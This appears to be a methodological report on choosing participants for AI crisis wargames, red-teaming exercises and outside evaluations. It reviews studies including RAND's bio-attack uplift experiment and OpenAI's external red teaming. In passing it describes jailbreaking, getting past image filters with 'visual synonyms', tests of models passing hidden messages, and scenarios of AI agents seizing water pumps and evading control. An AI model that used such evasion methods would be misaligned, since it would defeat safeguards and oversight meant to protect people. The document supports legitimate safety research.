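They explain the result by a "leveling effect", in which people who know little about a subject do better because they can rely on colleagues who know more. Players who said they had little familiarity with chemical, radiological and similar hazards averaged 80% in the mixed group and about 61% in the police group. Players who claimed good or very good familiarity averaged only 52.5%. Help from colleagues could explain why novices caught up with the people they were supposedly learning from, but not why they scored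 almost 30 points higher. Perhaps the categories contained too few people, or the players misjudged their own knowledge. Nobody took the test before the discussion, so the scores can't show that anyone improved.

The effect may be real, and it would be useful, because a lawyer who understands the reactor can suggest better options. But a questionnaire with one correct answer per question cannot show whether a mixed group thinks of more or better options.

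### What the players believe about AI

Two people with the same job can give opposite advice because they expect different things from AI. RAND saw this when it ran Two Moonshots, a scenario about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Predd and colleagues report that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

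RAND's staff observed this, but the cause could run the other way. A player who already wanted to confront China might have adopted the belief that justified it. Still, an organiser who chooses players from only one side of this argument will probably get one kind of option, even if the players come from many professions.

The organiser can easily check candidates' views before sending invitations by asking whether a country that reached AGI a year before its rivals would keep its lead, and how likely they think developers are to lose control of an AGI system. Asking beforehand matters because the discussion during the exercise will influence the answers. The organiser can then make sure that each view has several supporters, since a lone dissenter may keep quiet.

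### Officials, companies and civil society

RAND has also run exercises about what people outside government could do. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five of them, along with interviews and a literature review. It suggests that AI developers keep a separate risk department with a formal route for raising alarms; that big customers, investors and insurers make safety a condition of doing business; and that employers, unions and charities prepare to retrain workers. The officials who played Robot Insurgency came up with very different options, such as a back channel to Beijing and powers to shut down infrastructure.

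The players may not explain this difference, because the role and the scenario changed too. Someone who plays an insurer will talk about insurance, whatever their real job. Cibralic and colleagues also selected actions that are feasible under existing laws and market conditions, and some of their suggestions may have come from the interviews or the literature.

An experiment could separate these causes by combining two kinds of people (officials and executives), two sets of roles (government and business) and two scenarios. Six teams in each of the eight combinations would make 48 teams. Each cause could then be tested by comparing 24 teams with the other 24. By the formula in the previous section, that is enough to detect a difference of 5 options if teams vary as much as assumed there. Testing whether one cause depends on another, for example whether executives are inventive only when they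 play executives, would take about four times as many teams to detect a difference of the same size.

An organiser who can run only two sessions should keep the scenario the same and change either the roles or the people. Changing the people is more useful for deciding whom to invite next time.

### Who played Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail who played the 43 games of Intelligence Rising it studies. The players form four teams, usually of two or three people, representing the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38. University courses, other training courses and student groups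 accounted for half of these, think tanks and charities for seven, AI companies for four and insurance companies for two. The paper has no category for government departments.

At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. Twenty-one took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. None took place in China, although every game needed somebody to play the Chinese government.

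The facilitators noticed that players with a technical background concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions and markets. Players also came up with more inventive actions when arguing with teammates across a table than on video calls. *Team Creativity/Innovation in Culturally Diverse Teams*, a meta-analysis of research on work teams, partly supports this. It found a positive link between diversity and creativity in teams that worked in the same place, but not in those that worked apart. If an organiser has recruited a mixed group, it is probably worth paying for travel so that they can meet in person.

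European and American players were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and the facilitators doubted that confident portrayals were accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

Most of the people who played China in the games were Westerners with an interest in AI risk, so the games mainly show how such people imagine the Chinese government. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win a race to advanced AI, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

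Players on the government teams also struggled to invent new policies and mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. The facilitators took this as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. It could equally mean the players didn't know what governments can do, since so many were students.

All these observations come from three facilitators recalling up to four years of games, and they had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43. Each listed lessons, and they then sorted the lists together. They had been comparing notes throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers. They had also designed the game and ruled on the players' actions, and their rulings shaped what they later saw. For instance, they report that nationalising AI companies was harder in the United States than in China. The game's rules partly produced that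 result, because an American team that tried it had to pass an extra check representing opposition in Congress or the courts.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. A notetaker using a standard form to record each player's job and each team's actions would have fixed much of the problem with little effort. With 43 games, they might then have been able to check whether teams with more policy experience proposed different things.

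### Stand-ins, novices and senior people

Officials are busy, so organisers often use students or analysts in their place. The best general evidence on whether such substitutes behave like officials is *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), in which the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons between political elites and ordinary citizens who took part in the same experiment. The two groups generally responded to the experimental change in similar ways, and Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions.

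Students are probably adequate players for an organiser who wants to know whether some piece of information, such as proof of who launched an attack, makes players more aggressive. It is much less clear whether students would think of the same options as serving officials. A student may react to the proof as a minister would without knowing which orders the minister could sign that night. An experiment with 107 national security experts does not answer this question, because it compared them with language models rather than students. Until someone runs that comparison, former officials are probably the best substitutes for serving officials, because they know how government works and have more time.

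Even a real minister's choice in a game is weak evidence of what the same minister would do in a crisis. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) cites research showing that people predict their own decisions badly, even when they have reason to try. Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, advised organisers to record how players interpreted the information and which decisions they rejected, and why. The rejected decisions are also useful in themselves when the purpose of the exercise is to find options.

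His main warning is that a game about a new capability is useful for planning training but not much else if novices play it, because it shows how they "would flail around attempting to use" the capability. A game with expert players shows how people could use the capability well and where it might still fail. Novices rarely identify themselves as novices. In the research he cites, people in the bottom quarter for ability tended to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. In one naval game, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more new concepts.

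AI agents are new to most of the people who would handle a crisis involving them. Downes-Martin suggested sending players the documents in advance, testing the players online, and inviting the same core group back for repeated games so that they learn. He also advised looking for people who know two of the relevant subjects, since a short game doesn't leave time for specialists to teach each other. An organiser could set five factual questions about what current AI agents can and can't do, and should rewrite them for every exercise because the answers change within months. The report on the exercise should then state how much the players knew, because a group's view that it could simply switch the agents off is worth very little if none of its members understood them.

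Senior people bring authority and knowledge of what is politically possible, but they also affect how everyone else plays. According to Downes-Martin, players want to please their bosses, and in a naval game this can mean making sure that nobody sinks the aircraft carriers. Senior officers also sometimes change the rules halfway through because they think they have a better idea. Downes-Martin recommended getting them to agree to the procedure beforehand. It also helps to put people in a different session from their boss, and to include someone junior who does the work in question every day.

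### A roster for twelve players

Suppose that in a two-hour exercise, AI agents have seized a city's water pumps, and an emergency committee has to keep people supplied and regain control. Twelve players are enough to cover the main kinds of knowledge. Eleven play their own job, or one very close to it, because people are bad at portraying institutions other than their own. The twelfth plays the agents, so that the committee's decisions have consequences.

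| Seat | Reason for the seat |
|---|---|
| 1. Control engineer at the water utility | Knows whether the pumps can run without their computers, and for how long |
| 2. Junior pump operator | Knows how the night shift actually works, including shortcuts that managers have never heard of |
| 3. Engineer who builds AI agents | Can correct the committee when it expects too much or too little of the agents |
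| 4. Specialist in cyberattacks on industrial equipment | Understands both computer security and machinery, so can connect the engineers in seats 1 and 3 |
| 5. City emergency manager | Has handled real shortages and knows how many people and vehicles the city can call on |
| 6. Former national security official | Knows what the national government could offer, and has no current boss to please |
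| 7. Lawyer who works on emergency powers | Can name the law that an option would break, or a power that nobody else knew about |
| 8. Hospital manager | Knows which patients would be in danger first if the water stopped |
| 9. Logistics manager from a supermarket chain | Moves heavy goods every day, and may think of supplies that the city does not own |
| 10. Fraud investigator | Knows how criminals recruit strangers online, which the agents might also do |
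| 11. Organiser of home care for disabled residents | Knows who cannot walk to a water truck, and which volunteers could help |
| 12. Researcher who tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour | Plays the agents and looks for ways around whatever the committee decides |

Seat 12 follows another of Downes-Martin's suggestions, which is to make an opponent as dangerous as its capabilities allow when nobody can reliably portray how it thinks. The researcher should therefore use any method that current agents could manage, without guessing at what the agents want. The facilitator needs to rule on each move, and the players in seats 3 and 4 can say whether it is realistic.

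The list leaves out beliefs and demographic mix because the organiser can adjust both when choosing among candidates for the same seat. There are many logistics managers, for example, and their expectations of AI differ. If the first twelve people chosen all believe that engineers could shut the agents down within hours, the organiser should replace at least three or four with people who doubt it. If nearly all of them are men in their fifties from the same part of town, the organiser can probably find other candidates for most seats.

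Some people will cancel. RAND goes ahead with ten players, and this exercise could too, as long as seats 1, 3 and 7 are filled. The players in those seats tell the others whether an option would work, whether the agents could defeat it and whether it is legal, so the organiser should have a substitute ready for each of them.

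## Choosing people to red-team an AI model

Red-teaming an AI model calls for different people from a crisis exercise, because nobody has to play a minister or agree on a plan. Organisers mostly recruit paid crowd workers, experts in a subject such as medicine, security specialists, or members of a group that the model might harm. These groups tend to find different failures, but most of the evidence comes from comparing exercises that also differed in the model, the instructions and the time allowed.

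### Crowds with minutes and experts with months

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) covers six exercises, five run by AI companies and one held at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Some used handpicked experts, some used crowds hired online or recruited at an event, and some used language models to attack other models.

Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and people at the live event did only one task. Experts had far fewer limits. In two cases the red-teaming went on for six or seven months before the company released the model, and companies sometimes gave experts a version without its safeguards.

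The crowds mostly looked for failures that were quick to produce. Some people kept attacking in the same area because it was easy, so harms that take longer to produce may have gone untested. The experts chose other risks and explored them in more detail.

Expertise may not be the reason, since a doctor with 40 minutes might also choose something easy. Feffer and colleagues point out that none of the six exercises gave a crowd both plenty of time and open instructions. They think that combination could widen the range of failures found, but that experts would still have to help judge the answers. A crowd worker can recognise an insult but probably not a wrong drug dose. Before hiring a crowd, organisers should ask whether an ordinary person would recognise the kind of failure they are looking for.

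This also affects the order in which to bring people in. Feffer and colleagues analysed public comments on red-teaming that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had requested. Intel suggested starting with AI engineers and professional red teamers and adding subject experts when needed, to control costs. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wanted subject experts to work with people skilled at getting past a model's safeguards, and also wanted red teamers who resemble the expected users. Intel's order is cheaper, but it lets engineers decide which answers an expert should check, so a doctor won't see a medical error that the engineers miss.

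### What three red teams worked on

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared four sets of conversations. The first came from an exercise by Anthropic, an AI company, that used paid crowd workers. The second came from the DEF CON exercise, a three-day public contest in 2023 with eight models to attack. The third came from the researchers' own exercise at Google DeepMind, also called STAR, which gave each person detailed instructions. The fourth contained conversations in which ordinary users had reported a model for behaving badly. Software sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each set into 20 themes.

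The table below combines some of these themes and shows the counts as percentages. The last row gives the effective number of categories, the measure of variety introduced earlier, calculated across all 20 themes.

| | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON contest | STAR | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and malicious acts | 36.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Passwords and personal data | 3.5% | 25.0% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
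| Race and gender bias | 5.7% | 3.2% | 41.7% | 3.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Effective number of themes | 10.7 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

The DEF CON contestants are the closest of these groups to security specialists, and a quarter of their conversations concerned passwords and personal data, as one would expect of hackers. But they also attacked different models from the crowd workers, about a year later, and the contest's tasks and scoring may have steered them towards these topics.

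Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than detailed ones, but measured by the effective number, the contest was somewhat broader than STAR. STAR's instructions concentrated on a few harms, including hate speech and stereotypes, so its narrower coverage is not a fault. Detailed instructions direct people's effort where the organiser wants it, so the organiser has to know in advance what to look for.

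The biggest gap is in the row for advice and recommendations, which make up 30% of the conversations users reported and about 1% or less of each red team's. People trying to make a model misbehave rarely ask it for ordinary advice. Users may have reported answers that were merely annoying, so the red teams did not necessarily miss anything dangerous. Still, an organiser who wants to know how a model fails in everyday use should recruit some everyday users and let them bring their own tasks.

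### Matching people to the group that a harm concerns

STAR also tested whether it matters who attacks the model and who judges the result. Weidinger and colleagues recruited 313 people in the United States. Of these, 225 attacked a model and 286 judged conversations, with most doing both. The participants produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024. Each attacker received a randomly generated assignment that specified which rule to get the model to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also named a group to target, such as women, Black people or Black women.

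Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and other people carried out the rest. Members normally judged the resulting conversations too, but the researchers also had outsiders judge some of them for comparison.

| | Members of the group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Judged that the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Judged that the model broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |
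| Judged that it broke the rule, both rules together | 45% | 39% |
| Succeeded in making the model break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Succeeded in making the model break any rule | 41% | 35% |

Only the differences for hate speech and for both rules together are statistically significant. (The paper's text gives 30% instead of 39% for outsiders on both rules, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) Members and outsiders were about equally good at provoking failures, but they judged those failures differently. An organiser who can match only the attackers or only the judges should match the judges.

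However, a success rate does not show whether two groups found the same failures. Weidinger and colleagues expected members to know the insults and stereotypes that real abusers use, and may well have been right. To find out, someone would have to sort each group's successful attacks by type and compare the lists.

The judges also seemed to notice different things. Members more often objected to "positive" stereotypes and indirect references to their group, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's hateful remark. A panel of only members might therefore miss some problems too, so it's probably best to have a majority of members and a few outsiders.

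Two people judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave another rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. The third person usually weighed the arguments instead of simply siding with one judge. Nobody tested whether this gave better ratings than a third independent vote, but the written reasons showed where the rules were unclear. For instance, judges disagreed about whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it, and whether a model is at fault if the user tricked it. An organiser can settle such questions after a short trial run.

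Judging took 1,622 hours and attacking took 1,614, so a budget that covers only attackers will pay for about half the work. The researchers also fell short of their recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. Covering combinations of race and gender was still worthwhile. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations, including some groups of women of colour.

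Later in 2024, Singapore's media regulator and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public red-teaming, extended the idea to language and culture. Their exercise looked for bias in nine countries and languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exercise supplied data for new tests of AI models, but not whether local people found failures that outsiders would have missed.

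### Open recruitment and selection by score

Humane Intelligence also ran two linked exercises in the United States in 2024. The first was an online contest in September and October, part of a NIST pilot programme. Any adult living in the country could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models set up for everyday jobs fail as often as possible. The failures they sought were harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a guide to films and television.

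The second took place over three days at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The organisers picked the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online contest (the top 7%) and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked office software that four companies or developers had volunteered for testing. They looked for failures in six categories from a NIST list of AI risks and assessed whether the list was useful for red-teaming.

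Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises produce meaningful results and that other countries could copy them. Their short paper doesn't report how many failures either group found or of what kinds, so readers can't tell from it whether the top scorers were a good choice. They say the CAMLIS team had a broad mix of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, which is encouraging, but people with different backgrounds can still win a contest by using the same trick.

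Suppose five people attack the meal planner and the organiser can invite three of them to the next round.

| Candidate | Successful attacks | Kinds of bad advice found |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 12 | Ignores allergies |
| Bo | 11 | Ignores allergies; recommends crash diets |
| Cy | 10 | Ignores allergies; recommends crash diets |
| Di | 5 | Stores food unsafely |
| Ed | 4 | Overlooks food that reacts with medicines |

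The top three scorers made 33 successful attacks but found only two kinds of failure, while Bo, Di and Ed made 20 and found four. Choosing by total score favours people who find one weakness and exploit it repeatedly, so the organiser may end up with several people who all exploit the same one.

A better method would be to set a minimum score for competence, then choose whoever adds the most new kinds of failure. The organiser could also change the scoring so that the first success of each kind earns many points and repeats earn almost none. Some places should still go to the highest scorers, because a person with one unusual find may have been lucky. Skill at getting spoilers out of a film guide also may not carry over to office software.

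### Fifteen teams at RAND

RAND's study of biological attacks is the most detailed example of how a red team's make-up can affect its results. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested whether language models helped people write more workable attack plans. They used two models available in the summer of 2023, so their findings do not apply to current models, but the study's design is still instructive.

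The main experiment had twelve teams of three. Each was supposed to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. There were four scenarios, each with a different fictional attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and model A, and one had the internet and model B. Teams were assigned at random. They had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for at most 80 hours.

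Four biology experts then rated the biological side of each plan, and four security experts rated the operational side, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After a first round of scores, they met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it first, then the one who had given the highest, and after the discussion everyone scored the plan again. A plan's viability was the square root of the product of its biological and operational scores. Because an attack fails if either side fails, a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, while one with 3 and 3 gets 3.

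| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 lower than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the range RAND called satisfactory.

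Most teams with model A said it refused too many questions and that they went back to searching the web. In scenario 1, the team with model B thought it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the twelve. Organisers should therefore not rely on red teamers' own impressions of how much a model helped.

RAND formed three extra teams, all for scenario 3. Two consisted of people with relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 with model A and 1.25 with model B. RAND added the third after noticing that the ordinary teams were struggling to get help from the models. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards) but had no background in biology or operations. With model B they scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams.

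Three teams with the same scenario and model scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the study for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agreed that they were probably right.

The winning team's result doesn't show that organisers should hire jailbreakers. Jailbreaking had not helped the team much, according to its records, and RAND's researchers credited its biological score mainly to diligent reading of published research. The team also started and finished later than the others. Only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would bring the team's score down from 5.24 to about 4.7, below that of the best ordinary team. Because there was only one team of this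 type, nobody can tell whether its expertise, its diligence or the easier marking made the difference.

### Why twelve teams settle so little

Teams in the same condition differed a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. As in the earlier sample-size calculation, comparing four teams with eight gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.5 points or more. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8. A very large benefit from the 2023 models is therefore unlikely, but the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one.

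Detecting a difference as small as 0.22 with the same reliability would take about 260 teams in each condition, or more than 1,500 people in all. RAND's estimates are more optimistic. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a difference of about 1.0, and that ten times as many teams would be enough to detect 0.22. They were probably calculating the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant, but a test would often miss a real effect of that size.

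With so few teams, one unusual team can also change the result. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario. Without that team, the internet-only average would rise from 3.52 to 3.70, a shift almost as large as the difference between teams with and without a model.

Mouton and colleagues suggest giving future teams more similar skills and the same background information, which would make a model's effect easier to measure. They also want diverse red teamers, because real attackers are diverse. One exercise can't do both well, so organisers should use many similar teams to measure whether a model helps, or teams that are as different as possible to find out what attackers might try.

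Walsh also objected that a single score doesn't show why a plan would fail. Two plans with the same low score may fail for different reasons, and knowing those reasons could help prevent an attack. Mouton and colleagues likewise suggested scoring more aspects of each plan separately. Researchers could probably have learned more about variety from RAND's fifteen plans by also sorting them by approach and main flaw.

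OpenAI made a different compromise in an experiment that Walsh discusses alongside RAND's. Its participants worked alone on one scenario, which produced about 100 responses to compare. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" from its GPT-4 model, but critics noted that the result would have been statistically significant without a correction the company applied. People working alone provide far more data for the money than teams do. But the experiment tested whether participants could find information, not whether they could turn it into a plan, and the result may not hold for other scenarios.

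In 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of whether language models from mid-2025 help novices with practical laboratory work. RAND had asked whether mixed teams could write a better plan. A good plan may be carried out badly, and the team that wrote a plan may be unable to carry it out, so neither study can confirm or refute the other.

### Which people suit which question

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red teams focus too narrowly on the model. They want teams to start before anyone has built the system, by asking whether it needs AI at all and who might misuse it. They think engineers are best placed to find weaknesses in the model, policy experts to spot conflicts with regulation, ethicists to question its values and subject specialists to judge its effects in the world. They did not test this division of labour,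 but it is reasonable, and it means that an organiser should decide what the red team will examine before recruiting anyone.

| Question | People suited to it | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| What harmful answers can almost anyone get quickly? | A paid crowd, with little reward for repeating the same attack | Harms that take hours to bring out, or that a layperson would not recognise |
| Are the model's answers on a specialist subject wrong or dangerous? | Experts in the subject, working with someone who can get past the safeguards | Risks outside the subject, and mistakes that only a beginner would make |
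| Can an attacker defeat the safeguards or extract private data? | Security specialists | Bias, bad advice and other harms that need no attacker |
| Does the model insult or stereotype a group? | Mostly members of the group as judges, with both members and outsiders as attackers | Groups that nobody recruited, including combinations such as Asian men |
| What goes wrong in everyday use? | Ordinary users with their own tasks | Deliberate misuse |
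| Does the model help people plan serious harm? | Many similar teams with the necessary skills, some of them without the model, and independent expert judges | Approaches that teams with other skills would try, and whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Does the model help beginners do practical work? | Beginners, assigned at random to work with or without it | What a skilled attacker could do with it |
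| Should anyone build or release this system? | Lawyers, policy experts and subject specialists, together with engineers | Faults that appear only when someone tests the finished model |

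## Bringing in outside experts

An outside expert belongs neither to the organisation or profession that runs an exercise nor to the one that owns the system under discussion. Organisers have good reason to invite an expert who knows something that nobody on the staff knows, has no stake in the result, or has done the kind of work that an option requires and so knows whether it is practical.

These reasons often call for different people. Suppose a water company runs an exercise in which AI agents seize its pumps. A researcher who studies AI agents can explain what the agents could do, but probably doesn't know how long it takes to send out a water tanker. The company's retired operations director knows that, but may not want to hear that the control system he bought was a mistake. An auditor with no ties to the company could point out the mistake, but would first need someone to explain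 the system to her.

### A workshop on AI for disease surveillance

Violet teaming, which two researchers proposed in 2023, tries to bring technical and practical knowledge together in one exercise. It combines red teaming with blue teaming, in which people work out defences, and also considers the laws, budgets and institutions that surround a technology. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first workshop to try it.

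The subject was AI for "pathogen-agnostic biosurveillance", which means continuously testing samples from people and the environment for anything that might cause disease, including germs that nobody has listed in advance. The organisers divided the participants into groups of four or five, and tried to give each group at least one expert of each of these kinds:

| Kind of expert | Examples at the workshop |
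|---|---|
| Application | Researchers who work on biosurveillance |
| Technology | Computational biologists, virologists, people who use AI on biological data |
| Implementation and policy | Officials and contractors who run such systems, advisers on biodefence policy |
| Security | Analysts of AI security, experts on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction |

Each group followed one imaginary AI capability through three sessions, with about an hour of discussion in each. In the first session, the players acted as a committee advising the US Department of Defense and chose the capability that would help biosurveillance most. In the second, they played well-funded attackers and decided whether that capability was worth acquiring for a biological attack. In the third, they played government officials who had to put it into use while dealing with the dangers they had just found.

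Batalis and colleagues report two clear cases in which a group's options changed. In one, policy experts pointed out that a promising proposal needed legal powers the agency in the scenario didn't have, so the group revised it. In the other, a group worried that an intruder could make the system display a false laboratory result. Better computer security would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out, so the group added a rule that someone should phone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences.

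In the misuse session, the players also found, surprisingly, that their capabilities were little help in designing deadlier germs and made an attack slower and more complicated. Public debate at the time mostly concerned the use of AI to design such germs. The players thought an attacker would do better to corrupt the system's data and set off false alarms, either to distract attention from a real attack or to destroy trust in the system.

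There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this came from the people and how much from the format. The missing legal powers are the best evidence for inviting outsiders, since few biologists know what a particular agency may do. The telephone call is weaker evidence. Batalis and colleagues attribute it to the group looking beyond the AI system, but programmers might also have thought of it if asked to plan for the system's daily use. The format also seemed to make people more candid about misuse, because they were told about the third session at the start and knew they would get a chance to fix what they found.

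The organisers also moderated the groups, took notes and judged the results. With only one or two policy experts in a group, a mistaken claim about the law could easily go unchallenged. The report doesn't mention anyone checking the claim about legal powers afterwards.

An experiment could separate the effect of policy experts from the effect of the format by running four versions of the workshop: three linked sessions or one open discussion of the same length, each run with and without the experts. Twelve groups per version would make 48 groups, or about 220 people. The experiment with officials and executives proposed earlier uses the same number of groups, and this one could detect a difference of the same size.

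### Outside red teamers at OpenAI

AI companies have mostly used outsiders to attack finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI has done this since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the company's reasons, which include outsiders' specialist knowledge and independence. For example, scientists tested how well the o1 models could write instructions for biological experiments. Independent assessment also reduces conflicts of interest, or at least the appearance of them.

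The paper gives examples of what red teamers found. GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Other testers got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before releasing the system. These discoveries were useful, but Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many faults OpenAI's own staff found, or whether staff had looked for these ones and missed them. The examples therefore show that outside red teaming finds problems, but not how much it adds to testing by insiders.

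OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they know most about how the model was built and what it can probably do. When recruiting, they focused on natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and on misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. Outsiders can then suggest further areas. Letting staff choose first is efficient, but their blind spots also affect whom they invite. If a company's staff haven't thought about water systems, they won't invite a water engineer who could point out the omission. A company could reduce this problem by asking a few outsiders from unrelated fields to comment on the list of areas before it recruits anyone else.

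The version of the model that outsiders receive also limits what they can find. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model might be capable of, though the results may be out of date by the time of release. Outsiders who test the released product see exactly what users get, but by then it may already be causing harm. A company that wants to know about both the dangers and the defences needs to give outsiders access at least twice.

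Outside experts' findings can remain useful long after they leave. OpenAI asks them to record the request, the model's answer, the kind of harm, how serious it is and their reasoning. Its staff have turned some of these records into automatic tests they can repeat on later models. For instance, when red teamers found that GPT-4 could read and write encoded text, OpenAI developed further tests of whether one model could pass a hidden message to another.

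### Building a threat model and reviewing it

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could happen, including who or what would cause it, what they would need and how they would proceed. Outsiders can help build one or review a finished one. Someone helping to build it should suggest possible steps freely, including doubtful ones. A reviewer has to decide whether the finished account is good enough and take responsibility for that opinion, so anyone who also helped build it would be judging their own work.

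In an exercise about the water pumps, a fraud investigator might help build the threat model by suggesting that the agents could hire guards online. A reviewer who was not involved might ask why the whole account depends on the agents needing the pumps to keep working, which people who spent a week on the details are less likely to ask.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for both kinds of involvement in the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. They counted consultation with experts as part of a company's method for building threat models. They counted review separately, and only gave full marks if independent outsiders with relevant expertise were accountable for their opinions on the final version. The scores for review were low:

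| Score for outside review of threat models | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10% | Microsoft |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

A score of 50% means that the policy covers the subject moderately well, not that outsiders review half of the company's threat models. Anthropic got its 50% for expecting security audits to include an independent check of its threat modelling, but its policy promised no such check for its main areas of risk. The score is for the May 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, where the reviewers worked, had helped G42 write its policy.

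These scores measure written promises, which can differ from what a company does. OpenAI scored 0% for committing to have outsiders search for unknown risks, even though Ahmad and colleagues describe giving red teamers open-ended instructions for that purpose. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0% on this point, and Amazon scored 10%.

Written promises still matter, because governments have begun to attach legal duties to them. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own safety policy. In the European Union, companies can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a policy that meets set criteria. But a regulator has little to enforce when a policy says only that the company "may" consult outsiders. None of the twelve policies promised to let outside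 evaluators write up their findings without interference.

An organiser who can find only two outside biologists should probably let one help write the scenario and keep the other away until the draft is finished.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the research institute GovAI, argues that embedding evaluators is necessary because some risks depend on how a company uses its own models, which outsiders can't see if they can only prompt the finished product. GovAI recommends that evaluators start by examining how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents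 have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations say that evaluators should control their own reports, do no other significant business with the company that hosts them and take no payment that depends on what they find. They also say that a company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff. These disagreements would be particularly useful for planning an exercise because they show which assumptions need testing.

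At the end of September, six companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The document's steps are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

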